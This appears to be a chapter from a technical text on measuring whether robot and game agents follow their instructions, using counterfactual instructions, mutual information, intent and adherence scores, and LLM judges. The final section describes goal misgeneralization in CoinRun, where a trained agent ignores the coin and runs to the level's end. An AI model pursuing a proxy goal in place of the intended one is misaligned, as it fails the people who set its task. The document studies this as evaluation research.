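Asking a Crafter agent for a sword and then for a pickaxe, with the same materials each time, shows whether it distinguishes the two instructions. This test doesn't require a goal-free agent. More generally, an evaluator starts the agent in a scene where two goals are feasible, asks for one, restores the scene exactly, and asks for the other. The second request is a counterfactual instruction, meaning a different, feasible instruction in an otherwise unchanged scene. Only an agent that uses its instruction should switch goals.

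### An intervention on the goal

Outside such a test, instructions and scenes tend to arrive together. People ask for fish at the river and for wood in the forest, so an agent's behavior can match its instructions merely because both depend on the place. Testers break this connection by setting the instruction themselves while the starting state s₀ stays fixed. In the notation of causal inference, do(g) means that someone sets the goal to g. The testers compare

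P(c | do(g₁), s₀) with P(c | do(g₂), s₀)

where c is the goal that the agent completes. Any difference beyond chance must come from the instruction, because nothing else differed at the start.

Removing the instruction is a weaker test than changing it, because an agent may have a default task and still be able to switch to another on request. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the same 100 simulated scenes, each with six objects on a table. They used π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the *MESA* tests, after further training on similar scenes.

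| Instruction | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Names one object | That object: 74% | That object: 48% |
| Names a different object | The new object: 72% | The new object: 53% |
| Empty | Any object: 100% | Any object: 64% |
| Names an object that is not there | Any object: 99% | Any object: 66% |

The instruction did not control whether the robot grasped something at all, so someone who only removed it would have seen the robot go on grasping things, much as the humanoid robot went on breaking ice after a remark about the weather. Changing the instruction shows that the robot did use the words to choose the object. If it had ignored them and lifted at most one object per episode, its lift rates for the two named objects could have added up to no more than about 66%, the share of episodes in which it lifted anything, but they add up to 101%.

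A change in behavior also has to match the new instruction, because new words can trigger the wrong memorized routine. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labeled 381 episodes in which a robot running π0.5 faced a changed instruction or a changed scene. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of episodes and carried out an unrequested task from its training in 15%. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%.

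### Measuring the connection in bits

Mutual information measures how much the completed goal reveals about the specified one. If G is the specified goal and C the completed goal, then

I(G; C) = Σ P(g, c) × log₂ [P(g, c) ÷ (P(g) × P(c))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals. The result is zero when the agent's behavior is independent of its instruction. The same quantity equals H(G) − H(G | C), the uncertainty about the instruction before seeing what the agent completed, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common instructions, the maximum is 1 bit.

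*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes training agents to increase a quantity of this kind, with images as goals. It presents the training as a game in which one player receives a goal and acts, and the other guesses the goal from the final state. *Skew-Fit* (2019) adds that when the agent is perfect, the guesser has no uncertainty about the goal, so H(G | C) is zero.

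In this invented example, testers ask each of four agents for wood in half of its episodes and for a pig in the other half. Every episode ends with the agent getting either wood or a pig.

| Agent | Gets wood when told to | Kills a pig when told to | Average success | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Favors wood, ignores the instruction | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 bits |
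| Favors wood, responds somewhat | 90% | 40% | 65% | 0.09 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |

For the third agent, wood makes up 75% of all completions, so the calculation is

0.45 × log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.375) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.125) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.375) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.125) ≈ 0.09

An observer who saw this agent collect wood would learn little about its instruction, since it usually collects wood anyway. The fourth agent shows the main weakness of the measure, because its behavior depends completely on the instruction but it never does what it is asked. Mutual information measures how strongly the instruction influences behavior. A success rate or a table of specified against completed goals is needed to show whether the agent follows the instruction.

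Small samples inflate the figure. With two goals and N episodes, an agent that ignores its instruction will score about 1 ÷ (2N × ln 2) bits on average, or about 0.04 bits for 20 episodes.

A more serious error is to pool different scenes. If testers always ask for sheep on snow and for logs on grass, as Cai and colleagues did in one experiment, an agent that looks only at the ground completes the right goal every time and scores 1 bit over all episodes. Within either landscape, the score is 0 because there is only one instruction, so the completed goal can't provide any information about it. The appropriate measure is therefore I(G; C | S), the mutual information within each starting state, averaged over states.

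The same idea applies to single actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's action probabilities with a goal and those of a policy that does not know the goal. Averaged over states and goals, this divergence equals the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. The divergence can show that the goal affects the agent's actions even when it does not change the outcome, as when the arm moves differently towards the same wrong object.

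### When the picture gives away the task

In many robot benchmarks, a model can infer the task from the scene without reading the instruction. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, has a simulated arm and four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that it typically assigns only one task to each table layout, although the objects present would allow several. A model that learns which movement goes with each layout therefore fits the training data as well as one that reads the instruction. Chen and colleagues express this with two conditional entropies, H(task | instruction) and H(task | scene). Both are close to zero outside the Goal suite, which means that either the instruction or the scene is nearly enough to determine the task.

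Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how far the picture alone would take three models that had trained on LIBERO. These are their success rates:

| Model | All suites, with instruction | All suites, without | Object suite, without | Goal suite, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |
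| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, so a model that ignores language can succeed in at most about 10% of attempts. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded at almost exactly that rate. On the Object suite, removing the instructions did not measurably lower OpenVLA-OFT's success rate.

π0's low scores with an empty instruction could mean that it depends on language, or just that the empty instruction disrupted it. Only testing it with a different instruction can separate the two explanations.

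### New tasks in familiar layouts

Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF, in February 2026. They kept the LIBERO layouts and wrote 50 new tasks for them. Fifteen tasks involve objects that were only background in training, ten involve other objects on the table, ten are longer tasks with new targets, and fifteen involve objects that did not appear in the models' LIBERO training. Each model made 50 attempts per task. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They made the same two checks for the task the model had originally learned in that scene.

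| Model | Touched the new target | Completed the new task | Touched the old target | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

On average, all four completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. That includes π0, so its poor scores without instructions must have come at least partly from disruption. There were two exceptions. On the long tasks, X-VLA completed the new task in 47.6% of attempts and the old one in 9.1%. On the first group of tasks, where the instructions request objects that were previously in the background, π0 completed the new task in 34.4% and the old one in 19.1%.

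To check whether robots failed at new tasks because they lacked the skill, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the table and repeated the instructions from the first group of tasks. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average over three models rose from 20% to 40%. In many of the earlier failures, then, the robot could do the new task but went to the familiar object instead. The failures that remained could be due to a lack of skill or some other habit.

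They also tested π0.5 on a real arm. In each scene, it trained on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. One scene had three identical cups in a row, and the middle one was the target in the 20 demonstrations. The table shows which cup the robot went for in ten trials per instruction.

| Told to pick up | Middle cup | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle cup | 10 | 0 | 0 |
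| The left cup | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The right cup | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The mutual information is 0.28 bits out of a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58, and about 0.1 of the 0.28 bits probably comes from the small sample. In another scene, the robot had to choose among cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. It chose the wrong can only once in 30 trials, which gives 1.42 bits. So the same model with the same amount of training can follow an instruction that names a brand and mostly ignore one that names a position.

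After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often added the banana even when a new instruction mentioned only the apple. When the instruction reversed the order, the robot often still began with the apple.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, applies Lifshitz and colleagues' STEVE-1 formula to the robot's movements. It multiplies the difference between the movements computed with and without the instruction by a factor ω, which replaces 1 + λ. Setting ω to 1 leaves the instructed model's movements unchanged. Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for most models and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most on the picture. They computed the movement without an instruction using either the same model with the text removed or a second model trained on images alone.

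| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched the new target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance, second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Even with the better version, the robot completed the old task more often than the new one. For OpenVLA-OFT, using the second model cut completions of the old task from 78.6% to 41.0% but raised completions of the new one only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Making an old behavior less frequent does not give a robot the skill or understanding to do something else. On the real arm, guidance with a second model raised success by an average of 17.2 points.

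### Instructions that the model represents but does not act on

Many of LIBERO-CF's tasks require unfamiliar movements or objects. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the new task as similar to the old one as possible. Every instruction was to pick up an item and put it in the basket, and only the name of the item changed. The newly named item was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in training. They used the ten simulated scenes of LIBERO's Object suite, with six possible targets in each, and six real-world scenes.

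Two of the four models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In the table, an approach is a committed move towards an object or an attempt to handle it.

| Setting | Model | New target: approached / completed | Old target: approached / completed |
|---|---|---|---|
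| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% / 11.5% | 86.5% / 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% / 0.5% | 96.5% / 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% / 1.3% | 96.3% / 84.4% |
| Real scenes | π0.5 | 10.8% / 5.8% | 80.8% / 74.2% |
| Real scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% / 3.3% | 94.2% / 90.8% |

The robots hardly ever set out towards the new target, so lack of skill cannot explain these results. With their original instructions, the same models succeed in 98% to 100% of simulated attempts. Averaging that score with the scores for the five replacement instructions gives 17% for GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM, 18% for LingBot-VA and 26% for π0.5. A robot that always fetched the old target would succeed on one of the six instructions, or 17%.

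The instruction still had an effect, however. When Jiang and colleagues replaced all of it with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task in the Object suite fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Replacing only the nouns with random ones lowered it only slightly, to 96.6%. Naming a different visible object also changed the movements that all four models computed internally, though this analysis used only one episode per model.

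Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the requested object from a model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This rules out the object's name being lost at the input, but the result is less surprising than it sounds because the probes used activity at the positions of the instruction's own words. They also caution that a model may not use the information a probe can recover.

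Other measurements suggest where the link between instruction and action fails. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. Before π0.5 was trained on LIBERO, instructions that named the same object produced similar internal activity. After training, activity in the middle layers was instead similar for instructions given in the same scene. Both findings are consistent with a model that has learned to identify its task from the scene, though neither proves that this causes the failures.

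While π0.5 was doing one task, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal activity that its action module reads with activity from the start of another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. Replacing this activity can therefore redirect the arm, but the experiment doesn't show that changing the instruction alone would, because the inserted activity came from the other task's image as well as its instruction.

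### Teaching with counterfactual labels

If training scenes with one task each are to blame, adding a second task to the same scenes should help. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, did this without collecting new recordings. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide a robot's recorded journey at the points where it could have done something else.
2. Show each of these views to a vision-language model, which writes a different instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command to go with it, such as "turn right".
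3. Have a small policy that obeys simple commands generate the movements for the new ending.
4. Train the robot's model on the original recordings and the new endings together.

The model now meets the same view with several instructions, each with its own movements. Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on mutual information:

I(movement; instruction | view) ≥ H(command | view) − H(command | instruction, view)

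If each view comes with only one command, the right-hand side is zero. If each view comes with four equally common commands and the instruction determines which one is given, it is 2 bits. The paper presents the link between this quantity and actual instruction following as an assumption.

They tested the trained model on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in three real environments, where it did 27% better than an otherwise identical model trained without the new endings. They must mean percentage points, because they also write that the success rate roughly doubled. A robot arm trained in the same way doubled its success when other suitable objects were present, but did about as well as the standard model when there were none. This is the best evidence that the training improved the use of instructions, since better motor skills would have helped in both cases. The training worked even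 though human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels as correct.

A few real demonstrations have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four counterfactual tasks, alongside 20 of each familiar one. Without guidance, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials respectively, and with guidance, in 8, 20 and 30. Some of that gain may come from practice at the movements. Chen and colleagues instead used training scenes in which the same instruction required different movements. On a real arm, this raised success with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

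However, adding more data does not fully solve the problem. Hou and Zhao added demonstrations for five changed tasks to those for one original task, and success on the changed tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they included all 40 original LIBERO tasks, success on the changed tasks was only 4%. The failures are therefore partly due to the data, and the proportion of scenes with competing tasks seems to matter as well as their number.

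### The same test in a game

Testers can easily restore a scene in a game. Minecraft generates its terrain from a number called the seed, so they can use the same seed and starting point for every instruction. The starting point needs to have, for example, both a pig and a tree within reach. Testers then run many episodes with each instruction, end each episode when the agent gets its first pig or log, and tabulate the results. The Hunt scenes in *Attacca* already contain several kinds of animal in ten layouts per target, so testers could ask for each animal in every layout.

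The seed should stay the same across instructions as well as across models. *RIG* (2025) describes Minecraft tests that use the same seed and type of landscape for every model, but under conditions chosen to favor each instruction. This compares models fairly, but the agent may then be able to infer the task from its surroundings.

*EviCraft* (2026) comes closer to the required design by setting two assignments in the same ten saved worlds: to advance as far as possible through the game, and to collect as many types of item as possible. These goals overlap so much that an agent could do well on both without distinguishing them. A pig and a tree would be a better pair of goals because progress towards one is not progress towards the other.

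The alternative instruction must also be feasible in the scene. An agent told to shear a sheep will fail if there are no sheep, even if it understands the instruction. Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp every object and reach every destination in their new tasks. In a game, a script or a human player can check feasibility by attempting each goal from the saved start.

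Unequal difficulty is harder to remove. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the instruction named a new object and in none of 260 when it named a new destination. They conclude that the model never redirected itself to a new destination. But success rates alone don't show whether the robot delivered the object to the old destination or dropped it on the way to the new one.

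After the instruction changes, it helps to count how often the agent still completes the old goal. Suppose a Minecraft agent gets wood in 90% of episodes when told to. When told to kill a pig instead, it does so in only 10% of episodes and gets wood in 5%. The agent is bad at killing pigs, but the drop from 90% to 5% shows that the instruction changed what it did.

Finally, episodes that start from the same state can still unfold differently. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) models each tick of Minecraft's clock as a random draw that depends on the current state, so a pig may wander into the agent's path in one episode and away from it in the next. If an agent kills a pig in 7 of 10 episodes when told to and in 4 of 10 when told to collect wood, the difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 21, which could easily be due to chance.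 With 100 episodes per instruction and the same rates, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

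## Scoring what the agent tried to do

An agent that chases a pig for a whole episode without catching it has a success rate of zero and an undefined precision (0 ÷ 0), the same as an agent that stands still. A counterfactual instruction doesn't distinguish the two either if testers count only kills, because neither agent makes any. To tell them apart, testers have to score what the agents were trying to do.

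### Attempts and adherence

One way is to record a sign that the agent has chosen a target, such as approaching or grasping it:

attempt rate = (episodes in which the agent goes after the specified target) ÷ (all episodes)

Testers can also count attempts on wrong targets and calculate precision from attempts instead of completions. In this invented example, three agents each play 100 episodes with the instruction to hunt a pig.

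| Agent | Chased a pig | Chased a sheep | Killed a pig | Killed a sheep | Precision of kills | Precision of chases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 89% |
| B | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 11% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 89% |

Agent C chose its targets as well as agent A did, but sheep were easier for it to catch, so its precision on kills makes it look as if it ignored the instruction.

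Adherence is a similar measure for agents that work through a series of subgoals. It records whether the agent's actions serve the current subgoal, whether or not the agent reaches it. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) instead asks a language model whether the agent finished its plan. An agent that pursues its plan until time runs out adheres to the plan without completing it.

### Reaching for the only object on the table

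In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested simulated robot arms on 50 tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They count an intention as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. A fine-tuned version of the vision-language-action model π0 met this criterion in 84.5% of episodes, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. They conclude that such models usually identify what to do but often fail to carry it out.

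π0's 84.5% rate of correct intentions is weak evidence that the robot followed its instruction, because many of the scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. Adding other objects lowered the rate only to 82.9%, and replacing the object's name with a clue, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables", gave 89.5%. Making both changes lowered the rate to 38.9%.

An agent can also approach an object purely out of habit. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that still fetched the salad dressing when its instruction was "xxx", and that reached for the bottle's usual place after the testers had removed the bottle. Attempt rates, like completion rates, therefore need to be compared with a chance level.

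### How RoboFollow scores intent

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which the robot has to choose between several possible tasks. Their 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, four of which have 16 tasks each. They calculate that H(task | scene), the uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. They fine-tuned nine models on 50 demonstrations of each task.

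They divide each task into up to three stages: choosing the first object, carrying out the action, and finishing. The robot gets two scores:

- The Intent Score gives credit for going after the right object, place or branch of an "if" instruction, even if the movement fails.
- The Execution Score gives credit for physically achieving each stage's aim.

A robot that approaches the right block without grasping it earns credit for intent but not for execution. A finishing stage makes up 20% of the score, and the robot loses that credit if it then does something unrelated. Guo and colleagues do not publish the distances that count as an attempt or report checking the Intent Score against human observers.

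The tests have four levels. Suppose that in training the robot learned to "pick up the block to the right of the red ball".

- **L0** repeats a familiar instruction in its familiar layout.
- **L1** keeps the instruction but swaps objects, such as the red and green balls, so the words now refer to a different block.
- **L2** keeps the layout but describes the target in a new combination of familiar words, such as "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
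- **L3** changes both.

Here are the results for π0 and its successor π0.5 in two of the benchmark's four families of scenes. Each cell gives the Intent Score, then the Execution Score.

| Scene and model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, π0 | 98.2% / 98.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.1% / 0.0% | 15.7% / 0.8% |
| Spatial relations, π0.5 | 99.1% / 98.5% | 45.5% / 43.8% | 58.0% / 58.0% | 44.9% / 43.8% |
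| Spatial relations, π0.5 with no instruction | 16.0% / 16.0% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 16.6% / 16.6% | 17.4% / 16.6% |
| Object properties, π0 | 95.6% / 95.3% | 77.5% / 67.1% | 36.3% / 27.4% | 35.2% / 29.1% |
| Object properties, π0.5 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 77.5% / 69.4% | 32.4% / 24.6% | 34.2% / 26.7% |

Six of the nine models, including π0, scored 0.0% at L1. A robot that picked blocks at random would sometimes pick the right one, so π0's score suggests that it kept returning to the place it had learned to associate with the words.

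The row without an instruction gives a rough chance level. At L0, the robot without an instruction completed 6.3% of the tasks, or one in sixteen, which is what it would get by always doing the same task. Its Intent Score was higher, probably because some tasks share a first step. Six of the sixteen instructions begin with the block to the right of the red ball, so reaching for that block can earn partial credit on all six. By this standard, π0's 15.7% at L3 is not evidence that it used its instruction.

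### Why clumsiness does not explain the whole drop

The robots' Execution Scores and Intent Scores both fell. If the robots had only become worse at grasping, their Intent Scores would have stayed high. Guo and colleagues also used simple objects and tested only movements that the robots had practised in training. They conclude that poor execution cannot be the only cause, and that choosing the wrong thing to do is a major one.

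π0.5's results on spatial relations support this well. Its Execution Score is within two points of its Intent Score at every level, so when it went for the right block, it nearly always succeeded.

Poor execution can still account for much of a drop in performance. When Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 only on the object-properties scene, its Intent Score fell from 93.6% at L0 to 75.7% at L1, but its Execution Score fell from 89.0% to 42.0%. With the full training data, intent at L1 was almost the same and execution was 27 points higher. A success rate alone would not have shown that the gap between the two versions was almost entirely in execution.

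A low Intent Score doesn't show why the robot chose wrongly. It may have ignored the instruction or misread the scene. Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language part of π0.5 twenty questions about the scene, such as the color of the leftmost bowl, and it answered three correctly. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered nineteen correctly, but a robot built on it had an Intent Score of only 6.3% at L1, so understanding the scene better was evidently not enough.

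Amplifying the instruction had helped π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, but it hurt performance here. At a guidance scale of 1.5, the model's Intent Score at L0 fell from 93.6% to 43.6%. Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because these scenes allow many tasks, so the movement predicted without an instruction is too noisy to be a useful baseline.

They also ran a small trial on a real arm. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. In one attempt, it went for a blue cube instead of the red one. They did not calculate Intent Scores for this trial, and the two sets of instructions involved different tasks, so it is unknown how much of the gap came from wrong choices.

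### A judge model for each subgoal

Language models that play games write down their moves and often their reasons, which another model can read. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the player into a planner, which sets a subgoal such as standing to the left of a box, and an actor, which chooses moves until it reaches the subgoal or needs a new one. They measured adherence in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. They also tested their players on Crafter but did not measure adherence there.

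The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, gives one verdict on each stretch of play under a single subgoal:

subgoal adherence = (stretches marked FOLLOW) ÷ (stretches marked FOLLOW or VIOLATE)

The judge reads the subgoal and, for each step, the true game state and the actor's full response. It does not see screenshots, the planner's reasoning or other stretches. FOLLOW means the actions pursue the subgoal, even if the actor misreads the board or never achieves it. VIOLATE means the actions contradict the subgoal or pursue something else. If the episode ends mid-stretch, the judge rules on the moves made up to that point.

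The judge may answer UNKNOWN only when the subgoal contains nothing to carry out, and the rate excludes those stretches. The judge has to decide every other case, which stops it from avoiding hard ones but also means that a close call counts as much as an obvious one.

In one MiniGrid run, the subgoal was to move one cell east, but the actor mistook the empty cell ahead for lava and turned away twice. The run is hard to label because misreading the board is compatible with FOLLOW, but refusing to go east looks like VIOLATE. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report which label the judge gave.

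They tested 16 pairs of models on 200 Sokoban levels and 150 MiniGrid levels, with eight attempts at each. These are some of the combined results:

| Planner and actor | Input | Adherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in both roles | Screenshots | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | Screenshots | 94.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol in both roles | Screenshots | 80.1% | 71.8% |
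| GPT-5.6-sol in both roles | Text | 59.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B | Screenshots | 88.3% | 4.2% |

The two pairs with Opus 5 as planner had almost the same adherence, but their success rates were 53 percentage points apart. Li, Zhang and colleagues trace many such failures to disagreement about the board. Planner and actor described the same position differently in 64.0% of handovers when Sonnet 5 was the actor, compared with 26.5% when Opus 5 played both roles.

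GPT-5.6-sol, by contrast, succeeded more often but followed its subgoals less when it received the board as text. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the actor could now find a solution itself and no longer needed the planner. If so, low adherence to the subgoals wouldn't be a problem for someone who only wanted the puzzle solved.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report comparing their judge's verdicts with human ones. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was also one of the players, so it rated its own play. There is no obvious sign of favoritism, as it rated its own adherence lower than Opus 5's. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) avoids self-rating by using a different model to judge one of its agents.

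Tests of judges on other tasks are partly reassuring. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol with human annotators on desktop computer tasks, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall for each possible answer. The model scored 97.0 at identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at, against 98.4 for people, but only 74.7 at deciding whether the step made progress, against 94.1. Adherence depends mainly on the aim, which the model identified well. But the subgoals in that benchmark come in a fixed order, so the next one is easy to guess, and the purpose of a menu click is easier to identify than the purpose of one step across a grid.

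*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) examined plan adherence before Li, Zhang and colleagues did. It reports that its plan adherence judge agreed with human annotators in 86.4% of cases when scores were grouped into broad bands.

Overall agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) used judges for a different task, and GPT-5 agreed with people on 122 of 130 cases. But people had answered "yes" in 122 of the 130, and GPT-5 agreed with them on only one of the other eight. Adherence rates near 95% carry the same risk. If people would mark 95% of stretches as FOLLOW, a judge that marked every stretch FOLLOW would agree with them 95% of the time without detecting any violations.

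A judge may also see purpose in aimless movement. This is a particular concern for the pair of small Qwen models, which scored 88.3% on adherence even though it almost never solved a level and its actor's description of the board was completely correct in only 2.5% of the checks. The score could be accurate, since an actor that misreads the board can still be trying to reach its goal. But the judge also reads what the actor writes, and may give it credit for a stated aim that its moves don't serve.

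Testers could check the judge by giving it random moves, or by pairing each stretch of play with a subgoal from a different stretch. If the judge still answered FOLLOW 60% of the time, 60% would be the chance level, and an adherence of 88% would be much less impressive. Li, Zhang and colleagues report neither check.

### Where an attempt begins

Measures based on distance need no judge, but somebody has to choose the distance. The scripted Minecraft agent that could not recognize cows sometimes came within two blocks of one anyway, and a radius of five blocks would have given it more "attempts". Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results for several radii and applying the same rule to every target. Fang, Zhang and colleagues instead count coming near the right object as a correct intention, but count a wrong object as a wrong attempt only if the robot moves it. Under these rules,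 a gripper that hovered over everything on the table without moving any of it would get a full score for intention and no wrong attempts.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, avoided using a radius by rerunning failed robot episodes from the same start with two opposite corrections, such as moving the gripper left or right. The robot passes if its path under the first correction lies further in the requested direction than its path under the second. An agent that ignores the words would pass half the time. Ordinary models passed in about 53% of episodes, and models trained with a description of each movement passed in about 84%.

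This rule counts even a tiny difference in the paths as a pass, although Park, Kim and colleagues add that the specially trained models moved much farther than the others in the requested direction. But their responsiveness was limited in another test, where an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot and only the instruction indicated which side was open. In every successful episode, the gripper passed over the barrier anyway.

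Early movements are the hardest to score because they may fit several targets. Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to require distinct movements, and in later stages they check where the robot takes a block after picking it up. But the first reach still fits every instruction that starts with picking up that block. In Minecraft, if a pig stands in front of a tree, an agent walking towards the tree also approaches the pig and may come within any reasonable radius of both. Testers can avoid this by placing the pig and the tree on opposite sides of the agent, so that moving towards one takes it away from the other.

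## When the same behaviour fits more than one goal

Placing the pig and the tree on opposite sides of the agent separates two goals, but only because the testers thought of both. All the measures so far share this limit. Measuring precision requires a list of goals to count, a counterfactual instruction must name a second goal, and an attempt rate requires a set of possible targets. The testers choose these goals and targets, and an agent may be pursuing something they didn't include.

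Suppose an agent has learned to attack whatever is pink when told to "hunt a pig", and to hit whatever is tall and brown when told to "collect wood". In a meadow with one pig, one white sheep and one oak, it always does the right thing. Its precision and clean success are 100%, and the mutual information between instruction and outcome is the full 1 bit. A sheep dyed pink would reveal the difference between hunting pigs and attacking pink things, but testers would probably not add one unless they already suspected that the agent was relying on colour.

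### Finding the target or reproducing the picture

Seo and Yoon tested for one such coincidence in *Attacca*. The agents Attacca and ROCKET-2 receive a marked picture as their goal and are supposed to find the kind of object it shows. But an agent could also move around until its screen looks like the picture. If the picture comes from the same world and shows the target from close up, both goals lead the agent to the same place, within reach of the target.

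Seo and Yoon therefore used pictures taken close to the target, far from it, and in a different world. With a picture taken far away, an agent trying to reproduce the view would end up in a different place from one trying to reach the target. With a picture from a different world, no view available to the agent could match. The tasks were to mine diamond ore and to mine an oak log, and they ran 100 episodes for each combination of agent and picture.

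| Agent | Same world, close | Same world, far | Different world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2, retrained | 75% | 24% | 30% |
| Attacca | 89% | 89% | 81% |

Seo and Yoon conclude that ROCKET-2 reproduces the view in the picture it is given instead of pursuing the marked target. Its training pictures came from the same world as the play it imitated, so matching the view usually worked. Attacca's training pictures always came from other worlds, so matching the view could never work.

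ROCKET-2's success rates depend on where the picture was taken, but they don't show what the agent does when it fails. The direct evidence that it tries to match the view in the picture is one recorded episode per task. In the diamond episode, ROCKET-2 found the ore and walked up to it, then backed away and settled where its screen matched the picture. Trouble recognizing the ore would not explain that, but similar trouble could explain some of the other failures, since the target is presumably smaller in a picture taken from far away. Measuring where every failed episode ended would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that matches views should stop near the spot where the picture was taken.

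When given pictures from another world, ROCKET-2 often found the target but then failed to do anything useful with it. In a longer task, diamond ore came into its view in 27 of 28 episodes, but it finished mining in only 4 of those 27. Attacca finished in 39 of 42. ROCKET-2 may have failed because it was looking for the view in the picture, which does not exist in its own world, but poor control could also explain the failures.

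Attacca's results make view-matching a poor explanation of its behavior, but other goals could still explain it. A picture of diamond ore does not specify how much to mine, so in the longer task a script sets a quota of three and switches to the next goal once the agent reaches it. Until then, an agent that would have stopped at three behaves the same as one that would have mined every diamond in sight.

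### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that provides the best-known case of two goals coinciding. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and agents receive no instruction, so they can learn the intended goal only from the reward.

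Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than the goal its reward was meant to teach. This differs from a loss of ability, in which the agent would have died or got stuck.

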